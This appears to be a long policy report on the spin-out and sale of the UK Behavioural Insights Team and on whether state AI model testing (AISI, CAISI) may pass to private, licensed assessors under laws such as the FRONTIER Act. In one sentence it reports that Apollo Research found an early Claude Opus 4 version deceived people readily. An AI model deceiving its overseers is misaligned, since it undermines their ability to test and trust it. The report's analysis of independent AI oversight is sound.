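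The government had little evidence by then about how well such companies worked. Its first, MyCSP, had taken over the administration of civil service pensions in 2012. The National Audit Office (2013), which audits government spending, noted that ministers had justified MyCSP as a "pathfinder" that would teach them about productivity. It also reported that 6 percent of pension payments by value in 2011–12 had been wrong because of a problem with employers' data, which the company inherited. The report came out in September 2013, four months after the competition for BIT had opened. Ministers were therefore doing something BIT would have advised any other department against, which was repeating the model before they had results from the first attempt.

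BIT's managers may also have wanted to leave government because a company would not have to pass another review to stay open, though nobody involved gave this as a motive. After the 2012 review, the prime minister had given the team two more years, and the company began trading a few months before that time ran out.

### Objections to the deal

The Public and Commercial Services union, which represents civil servants, called the plan "backdoor privatisation" and said there was nothing mutual or employee-led about it. In the union's poll, only 16 percent of civil servants wanted to explore becoming a mutual. The poll is weak evidence about BIT, whose 16 staff were hardly typical, and BIT's managers seem to have wanted the change. The union's case was stronger on ownership, because the employees held 35 percent of the shares and could not outvote the government and Nesta together.

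The second dispute was about disclosure. On the day of the announcement the Cabinet Office refused to reveal how much Nesta had paid, citing commercial confidentiality. The National Audit Office expects ministers to publish the details of such sales, so it raised concerns, and the Cabinet Office gave way. The Independent then questioned how much of the £1.9 million would be paid in cash, since part of it consisted of services. Maude replied that the taxpayer would not lose out, and that spin-outs released the "hidden entrepreneurs" in the public sector. He did not explain in his reply how the Cabinet Office had valued the company.

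The satirical magazine *Private Eye* complained that BIT was charging departments "eye-watering rates" for work that government used to do itself, according to Daily Research News' *Nesta Buys 'Nudge Unit' Behavioural Insights* (2021). This is the most serious objection, because overcharging could cost the public more than the shares were worth. Testing it would require comparing BIT's fees with the full cost of civil servants doing the same work, including pensions and offices. Hart's *Behavioural Insights Team* (2019) gave Parliament each department's spending on BIT over five years, but not what the same work would have cost in-house.

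### Nesta buys the rest

Nesta became the sole owner of the Behavioural Insights Team on 10 December 2021. It paid £15.4 million for the 70 percent it did not already own, which valued the company at £22 million, according to the Behavioural Insights Team.

| Owner | Share in 2014 | Share before the 2021 sale | Received in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | 35 percent | 30 percent | £6.6 million |
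| Employees' trust and individual shareholders | 35 percent | 40 percent | £8.8 million |
| Nesta | 30 percent | 30 percent | Nothing, as the buyer |

Some time after March 2015, the Cabinet Office's stake fell by five percentage points, and the employees' trust and individual shareholders gained the same amount between them. At the 2021 price, those shares were worth £1.1 million. Whether taxpayers lost money depends on what the Cabinet Office received for the shares at the time.

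Nesta's chief executive, Ravi Gurumurthy, wanted to combine BIT's skill in running experiments with his charity's endowment and its expertise in data and design. BIT would remain a consultancy and put its profits back into the two organisations' work. The Cabinet Office was also selling other holdings, so the sale of BIT looks more like part of a wider sell-off than a judgement on nudging. The Cabinet Office reported that in the same financial year it disposed of its shares in AXELOS and in a debt-collection venture, the second at an accounting loss of £4.3 million.

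The £6.6 million was a reasonable return on a stake in a business that had started with 16 people and no premises, but it is small compared with what the government might have spent as a customer. If departments had overpaid BIT by about £840,000 a year between the spin-out and the sale, the overpayments would have cancelled out the whole sum. The government was still a customer when it sold its stake. One contract in the Cabinet Office's *Framework Schedule 4* (2021) ran from August 2021 to January 2022.

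### How the company grew

BIT made money from the start. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2014-2015* reports that the government's share of the company's results for its first 14 months was £513,000. Since that share was 35 percent, BIT's total profit must have been about £1.5 million. The government received no dividend that year.

By the end of 2021 BIT had an annual turnover of more than £20 million, about 30 times what it had earned from clients in its last months as part of the Cabinet Office. It had subsidiaries in the United States, Australia, Singapore, Canada and France, and teams in Indonesia and Mexico. It had worked with governments in more than 50 countries.

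Growth seems to have stopped after that. Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* for the year to March 2024 mentions seven BIT offices and work in 80 countries, but the Nesta group's spending on trading activities, which include BIT, fell from £25.1 million to £23.2 million. The commentary beside these figures describes an increase, but it appears to be left over from the previous year's report. BIT's aims for the following year included "financial resilience", which suggests that money was tight. A business directory, Endole's *Behavioural Insights Team (BIT)*, more recently listed 200 employees and a turnover of £25.7 million. It does not date the figures, so they are only weak evidence that BIT has cut its staff by a fifth.

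The Behavioural Insights Team almost certainly gets a smaller share of its income from the British government than it did in 2014, when it called the Cabinet Office its "first and principal client". Consolidate's *Behavioural Insights Ltd*, a page of public records about the company, lists five contracts with British public bodies in 2025, together worth £412,008. That total would be about 2 percent of a £20 million turnover. The true share is probably higher, because such lists miss small jobs and work under contracts from earlier years. The National Audit Office, one of the five buyers, paid £13,969 for a day of training.

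### Man against machine, for two departments

The state now buys research from its former team. In early 2024, the culture and science departments commissioned BIT to test whether generative AI could help produce rapid evidence reviews, which are quick summaries of academic research for officials making policy. At the time, the science department also ran what is now the AI Security Institute. BIT carried out two reviews of how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in Britain. Researchers wrote one unaided. For the other, they used AI tools, including Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4, to find, select, analyse and summarise studies.

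PublicTechnology (2025) gives the hours for each stage.

| Stage | Researchers alone | Researchers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and synthesis | 55.5 | 34.5 |
| Choosing studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27.5 |
| Reported total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23 percent less time overall. Its first draft was finished in well over a third less time, but needed more revision, which used up part of the time saved. Officials in the two departments judged the human draft stronger. The reviews reached similar conclusions on two points out of three, but had only four sources in common out of the 38 they cited between them.

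BIT compared only one review of each kind, so the difference in hours could easily reflect the particular researchers or the topic, and BIT warned against generalising. The AI tools are also several generations out of date. The small overlap in sources may be the more lasting finding, but two human teams might have differed just as much, and BIT had no second human review to test this.

BIT had some interest in the outcome, because it was building AI tools for its own clients and recommended further work on using AI in evidence reviews, which is the kind of work it sells. But it reported that the officials preferred the human draft and that AI was "not yet a game-changer", so there is no sign that it skewed the findings to suit its business. Civil servants could have run the exercise themselves, since it needed only a few hundred hours of research time. Hiring BIT gave the departments experienced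 reviewers at short notice, but much of what those reviewers learned about the tools stayed with the company.

### Clients, secrecy and ministers

When BIT was part of government, a board under the Cabinet Secretary agreed its priorities. Once it became a company, it took work that clients would pay for, within limits. Nokes (2017), in *Behavioural Insights Team*, told Parliament that BIT's articles of association restricted it to work that promotes the public good. She also said that the Cabinet Office's representative attended board meetings about once a month and received details of BIT's clients.

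"The public good" can cover a wide range of work. BIT has run public forums for Meta on the principles that should guide AI chatbots. It has also worked with the drug company Novo Nordisk on preventing childhood obesity in six countries, including Japan and Brazil. People who study private influence on behavioural research worry about this sort of arrangement because Novo Nordisk sells obesity medicines, although a successful prevention programme would leave the company with fewer future patients.

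But Nesta's ownership has also pushed the unit towards changing systems. Chater and Loewenstein had criticised behavioural scientists for trying to fix individuals instead. Nesta's work on obesity concentrates on the food that shops and restaurants sell, because it considers that more effective than relying on personal responsibility. It has called for compulsory health targets for large supermarkets, which it estimates would cut obesity by about 23 percent. A team in the Cabinet Office could have given ministers the same advice in private, but it could not have campaigned for a law they had not adopted.

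The loss of openness was clearer. Freedom of information law applies to departments and to companies wholly owned by the public sector, so it stopped covering BIT in 2014. When an MP asked in September 2017 which firms had lent staff to BIT, Nokes declined to discuss its staffing, citing commercial confidentiality. That December, Nokes gave the same reason for refusing to describe the data behind Predictiv, a BIT product for reaching members of the public. The Cabinet Office still owned part of BIT at the time and was represented on its board.

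The change mattered less for the publication of trials. Clients already had some say over publication, and BIT's publication record in government was incomplete too. Some claims made for BIT became more modest. Early publicity had overstated the effect of its jobcentre trial in Loughton, but in 2021 Gurumurthy cited only a 3 percent improvement, from trials with over 110,000 people. Larger samples explain the more modest claims better than the change in ownership does.

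BIT kept much of its access to ministers through personal connections rather than its place in government. Halpern continued to advise the government while running the company. Gus O'Donnell, who had been Cabinet Secretary when the team began, chaired its academic advisory panel (Centre for Science and Policy, *Behavioural Insights Team*). In 2022 a former minister, Liz Sugg, took a paid seat on the board after seeking advice from the committee that checks such appointments (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2022). She stayed for about a year. According to Gurumurthy, BIT also contributed to the tax on sugary drinks, which Britain introduced four years after the team left government. Such links can be as useful as a place in government, but they are harder for Parliament to see and they end when the people move on.

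### The units that stayed

The American and Australian units, OES and BETA, help show what might have happened to BIT without the sale. Both take money from partner agencies, and both have lasted about a decade inside government, through at least one change of governing party. A nudge unit can therefore earn fees and survive without becoming a company, although BIT's managers could not have known that in 2013.

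Neither unit has grown nearly as large as BIT or built a comparable business abroad. BETA completed just over 150 projects in its first ten years, while BIT ran more than 700 trials in eleven, although a project is not the same as a trial. The gap also partly reflects BIT's head start and larger market. But a civil service team would have struggled to match BIT in opening a subsidiary in Singapore or in twice winning a contract to support the French government's own behavioural unit. Most of BIT's overseas work is due to the sale, though some would have come anyway, since New South Wales was already a client in 2012.

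British departments had alternatives to BIT. Some had run trials before it existed, and several departments and agencies later employed their own behavioural specialists. Companies House's *Using behavioural insights to improve our customer communications* (2019) describes how the agency, which registers companies, uses nudges in its own communications. It brought in BIT for a large trial of ways to persuade firms to file their accounts online instead of on paper. It makes sense for an agency with over four million companies on its register to do the routine work itself and hire specialists for a big experiment.

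After 2014, departments had to pay for BIT's time, which may have encouraged them to recruit their own people. The sale was probably not the main cause, because departments also recruited their own people in countries that never sold a nudge unit. In the OECD's worldwide survey of institutions, teams inside a single department or agency outnumbered central ones by about three to two. Trials would very likely have kept spreading through British government if BIT had stayed in the Cabinet Office.

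The effect on BIT's influence is harder to judge. The team had depended on David Cameron and a few senior officials, and Cameron resigned in 2016. If BIT had still been in the Cabinet Office, his successor could have closed it or put it to work on her own priorities. It was safer as a company, but a new prime minister could also ignore it without having to make any decision about it.

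## Whether government AI testing will move into private hands

BIT left government all at once, taking its staff, its name and a guaranteed customer. State AI testing could move into private hands in the same way, but there are three other routes. Governments could pay outside organisations to run tests for them. They could license private assessors and require developers to hire them. State bodies could also lose their testers one at a time to developers and new firms. In 2025 and 2026 the biggest moves were towards licensed assessors. That route is the least like BIT's, because no law required anyone to hire a nudge unit.

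### Selling the state body

Low pay and limits on hiring may have helped push BIT out of government. AISI also pays less than companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing in top technical people. Ministers have also let it grow, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to over 100 technical staff now.

Customers would be a bigger problem. A private AISI could sell to the developers it now tests at public expense, but then its clients would be the subjects of its reports. It could also sell to foreign governments, as BIT did, but AISI already works with several of them as a partner, including Australia and Germany under 2026 agreements. Inspect, its software for running model evaluations, might have been its main product, but AISI gives it away, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use it.

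The British government has been moving AISI into the Cabinet Office, the department that BIT left. There is no known plan to sell AISI or CAISI.

### Paying outsiders to test

AISI already uses outside help. It ran joint experiments with the security company Irregular and paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about automating their own work. In November 2024 it offered bounties for new evaluations and for software that lets a model act as an agent. It also planned to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review its 2026 testing incident.

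These arrangements resemble Companies House's use of BIT for one large trial. The public body remains the client, so it chooses the question and receives the answer. But a body that bought most of its tests would slowly lose the ability to judge them, because much of what the testers learned would stay with the contractor.

METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, also test models at developers' invitation, and the results can be unwelcome. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic published that advice when it launched a later version.

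METR relies mainly on donations. It said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free access and computing credits. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, to investigate the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is about three times what OES estimated in 2021 for a year's work on an entire evaluation. OpenAI paid for the tokens, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* attributes the attack to OpenAI, so METR was investigating a company that was covering its computing costs.

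An investigator that relies on a developer's credits can be only as thorough as those credits allow. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and an investigator without the credits might have found less.

### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to grow the private industry that checks whether AI systems work as they should. It counts 524 companies in the British market, which together added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and estimates that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a similar figure, but for 2030.

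The plan covers all kinds of AI products, whereas AISI concentrates on security risks from advanced models. Most of the growth the government hopes for would therefore not replace AISI's work. The part of the plan closest to AISI's field is an £11 million fund for new ways of checking highly capable systems, which was due to open for applications in spring 2026. If the tokens for each investigation cost as much as they did for METR's inquiry, £11 million would cover the tokens for only a few dozen investigations.

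The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of this work: certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It saw few technical standards to check firms against, and it thought certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that did not exist. Assessors also had trouble getting information because companies feared exposing trade secrets. One possible remedy, which AISI has tried with Anthropic and OpenMined, is a secure computing environment that lets an assessor examine a system without exposing private information.

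In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a list of the skills that assessors need. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory are already central to the wider plan's work on innovation and measurement, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a much larger role for AISI in the British AI testing market. AISI would develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool, so that new firms would not have to build their own. It would also help the government decide what to require of firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, where Britain may want domestic suppliers. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which decides whether testing and certification bodies are competent, could then certify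 firms that met the requirements, giving buyers a list of suppliers they could trust.

The proposal is partly a response to AISI's dependence on voluntary access. An institute that set standards for a whole industry would still be useful if a foreign government denied it access to the newest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff.

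Their plan also moves faster than the government thought wise in 2025. They would need to show that good enough standards for accrediting firms now exist, or that AISI could write them quickly. An institute responsible for helping British firms win business could also have a conflict of interest, because it would have a reason to set requirements that those firms could meet.

Under Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan, AISI would stay in government and help create the companies that sell the tests, whereas BIT was itself the supplier. The equivalent in 2013 would have been to keep BIT in the Cabinet Office to set standards for private nudge consultancies.

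### Licensed assessors in the United States

American lawmakers call such a private assessor an independent verification organisation. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early version of the idea promoted by Fathom, an AI safety non-profit. Companies would volunteer for checks and receive some legal immunity if they met safety standards. Several states and members of Congress have since taken up different versions of the idea.

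| Law or bill | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires leading developers to have an outside audit every year | The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Creates a voluntary scheme for recognising independent assessors | The governor signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Sets up a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones | The governor signed it in September 2026 |
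| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a state commission to recommend a licensing law | Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Requires the largest developers to hire federally licensed assessors | Members of the House introduced it on 23 July 2026 |

California's two laws work together, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but Stan reports that the state has until 2028 to certify its assessors. Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor must check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. A company that promises little could therefore pass easily.

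Critics of the Illinois law doubt that anyone can do the audits it requires. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objects that there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for these models, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to comply by January 2028. Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) also argues that the law depends on a profession that does not exist. The objection is right about 2026, but the deadline may create the profession. However, a legal duty creates demand for audits whether or not they are good, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

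The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most ambitious of these proposals. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the assessors. An earlier draft, from June, would have given that job to CAISI, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers would have to hire a licensed assessor if, over three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Assessors could see unredacted records and speak to staff. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate the conclusions first.

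Under the bill, the government could revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved had inadequate protections, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold them accountable mostly through the risk of losing their licence. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

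Supporters of private audits often point to accountancy, where Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. The Transparency Coalition takes the collapse as a sign that auditors have a lot to lose. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen, and the immunity in the FRONTIER Act would give AI assessors less to fear.

The bill also gives private firms an unusually political task. It defines protection as acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so an assessor judging a company's safeguards would have to weigh commercial and social benefits against possible deaths. The commerce secretary could still suspend a model in an emergency, but a firm hired by the developer would make the routine judgements.

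The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors, but as of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since its referral to two House committees. Even if the bill passes, it would not necessarily take testing away from the state, because the assessors would mainly examine a company's risk management and government agencies could still test the models.

### Testers who change sides

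Staff have moved between developers and state testing bodies since those bodies began. AISI hired senior people from developers, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had led CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. Sunak and Clifford also took roles at Anthropic, but neither had tested models.

These cases are too few to show how often ordinary testers leave for the companies whose models they examined. Britain publicly vets the new jobs of former ministers and its most senior officials, which is why the letter about Sunak's post was published. Departments handle most junior cases themselves, so outsiders would rarely hear about a restriction on an individual tester.

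If AISI banned its testers from working for any developer for two years after they left, it would have even more trouble recruiting people who already accept lower pay to join. A narrower rule requiring testers to report any job talks with a developer and immediately stop working on its models would do less damage. The FRONTIER Act would require the annual audit report to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, and a state body could keep a similar list for each evaluation.

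The government at least kept shares in BIT when its staff left together, but it gets nothing directly when testers leave individually. It may benefit indirectly if those who join a developer make its models safer, but they also take with them knowledge of how the government tests.

### When should the state do the testing itself?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine existing inspection systems to look for an answer. These cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each system, they recorded who developed the inspection method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

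Their rule for deciding who should inspect has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the inspection is. It is more critical if mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking a company's claims is expensive, or if the work involves sensitive information. The more critical it is, the more it needs a public body or an inspector that a public body appoints.
2. If the inspection is less critical, ask who can do it efficiently. A large number of routine inspections favours private firms.
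3. Choose the inspector whose independence, skills, resources and access fit the answers.

Public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of an aircraft inspection. Private firms check the security of radio devices, where the potential harm is smaller and there are far more products to examine. A public body checks those firms.

Stein and colleagues recommend that the state take a direct part in AI tests that need sensitive knowledge or deep access to a model, such as attempts to get it to help with biological weapons. Private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and could run standard question sets that need only ordinary access. Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body would then need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They scaled the staff of other inspection bodies to a $25 billion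 AI industry, which gave 600 to 900 people on the aviation model but only 100 to 200 on the medical device model. AISI's technical team is at the bottom of that range.

This is a useful way to separate tasks that people often lump together as "testing", but it is weaker as evidence because Stein and colleagues describe how nine industries arrange their inspections without measuring whether the arrangements work. Their scores for AI are also very uncertain. They average features such as potential harm and market concentration on a scale from 1 to 3. Accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. At the bottom of that range, AI would look more like finance than nuclear power, and the case for private inspection would be much stronger.

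The division could also change over time. In several of the nine industries, including aviation and medical products, public bodies learned from years of close access, wrote clearer standards, and then let private auditors do more. If AI follows the same path, AISI's success in making tests routine would help move that work to private auditors.

### Why a developer's money is different

Public bodies that pay a nudge unit have some influence over it, but a department is usually harmed itself if the results it pays for are too flattering. If HMRC keeps a reminder letter that does not work, it collects less tax than it could have. Officials may still enjoy announcing a success, so there is a conflict of interest, but the department as a whole has a reason to want accurate results.

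An AI developer may gain from a wrong test result. Suppose that launching a model now, rather than after months of repairs, is worth $500 million to the developer. The model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, of which the developer would bear $10 billion in damages and lost business. The expected cost to everyone is $1 billion, so delay is better unless users would gain a great deal from the earlier launch. But the developer's share of that expected cost is only $100 million, so the developer does better by launching. It would therefore gain from a lenient test even if it cared nothing for publicity and calculated the risk correctly.

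Letting companies choose their own tester adds to the problem. Stein and colleagues expect an auditor chosen this way to be lenient because it wants to be chosen again. The American nudge units' records showed little sign that their partners rewarded good results this way, but those partners had no product launch at stake.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters a great deal who pays the auditor. Stein and colleagues cite a randomised trial that Esther Duflo and others (2013) ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and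 their factories then polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only some of these protections. For the annual compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could choose another the next year. Having the government assign auditors would fix this more directly. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for state and outside testers with both public money and industry fees, which would also make METR-style credits less necessary.

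### What pulls testing out, and what holds it in

Low public pay draws testers to companies, but it does not necessarily move the testing itself out of government, since a charity may also struggle to match developers' salaries. A government can also afford computing more easily than a non-profit can, and the developer can supply it more cheaply than either. High costs therefore increase dependence on developers, whoever does the testing.

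Demand is a stronger reason for private testing. According to techUK, investors now ask for evidence that AI systems have passed checks, insurers consider it and buyers require it in contracts. A team the size of AISI could not examine every product a bank or hospital wants to buy. Similar demand helped BIT grow, but demand for testing is much weaker for the most advanced models, which only a few companies make.

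Some tests stay inside the state because they require secret knowledge. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon may need to know how such weapons work, and the United States has moved part of this testing into classified settings. Governments could give private testers security clearance, as they already do for the staff of defence contractors. Stein and colleagues propose clearance for any auditor who gets deep access to a highly capable model. But clearing people takes time, and it would favour a few established firms, whereas Fathom wants a competitive market.

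The need for agreements with other governments is another reason to keep at least the most sensitive work in a public body. AISI's 2024 agreement with its American counterpart covered joint tests, shared access to models and exchanges of staff. A company could not make such promises on Britain's behalf. Foreign governments were happy to hire BIT, but its work was less sensitive, since a leaked draft of a letter would have harmed nobody.

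These forces affect different kinds of work, so they are more likely to split AI testing than to privatise all of it. Management audits and standard question sets could go to private firms while weapons tests stay with the state. The state would still need people who do enough testing themselves to recognise a bad private audit, and the new firms would most want to hire those same people.
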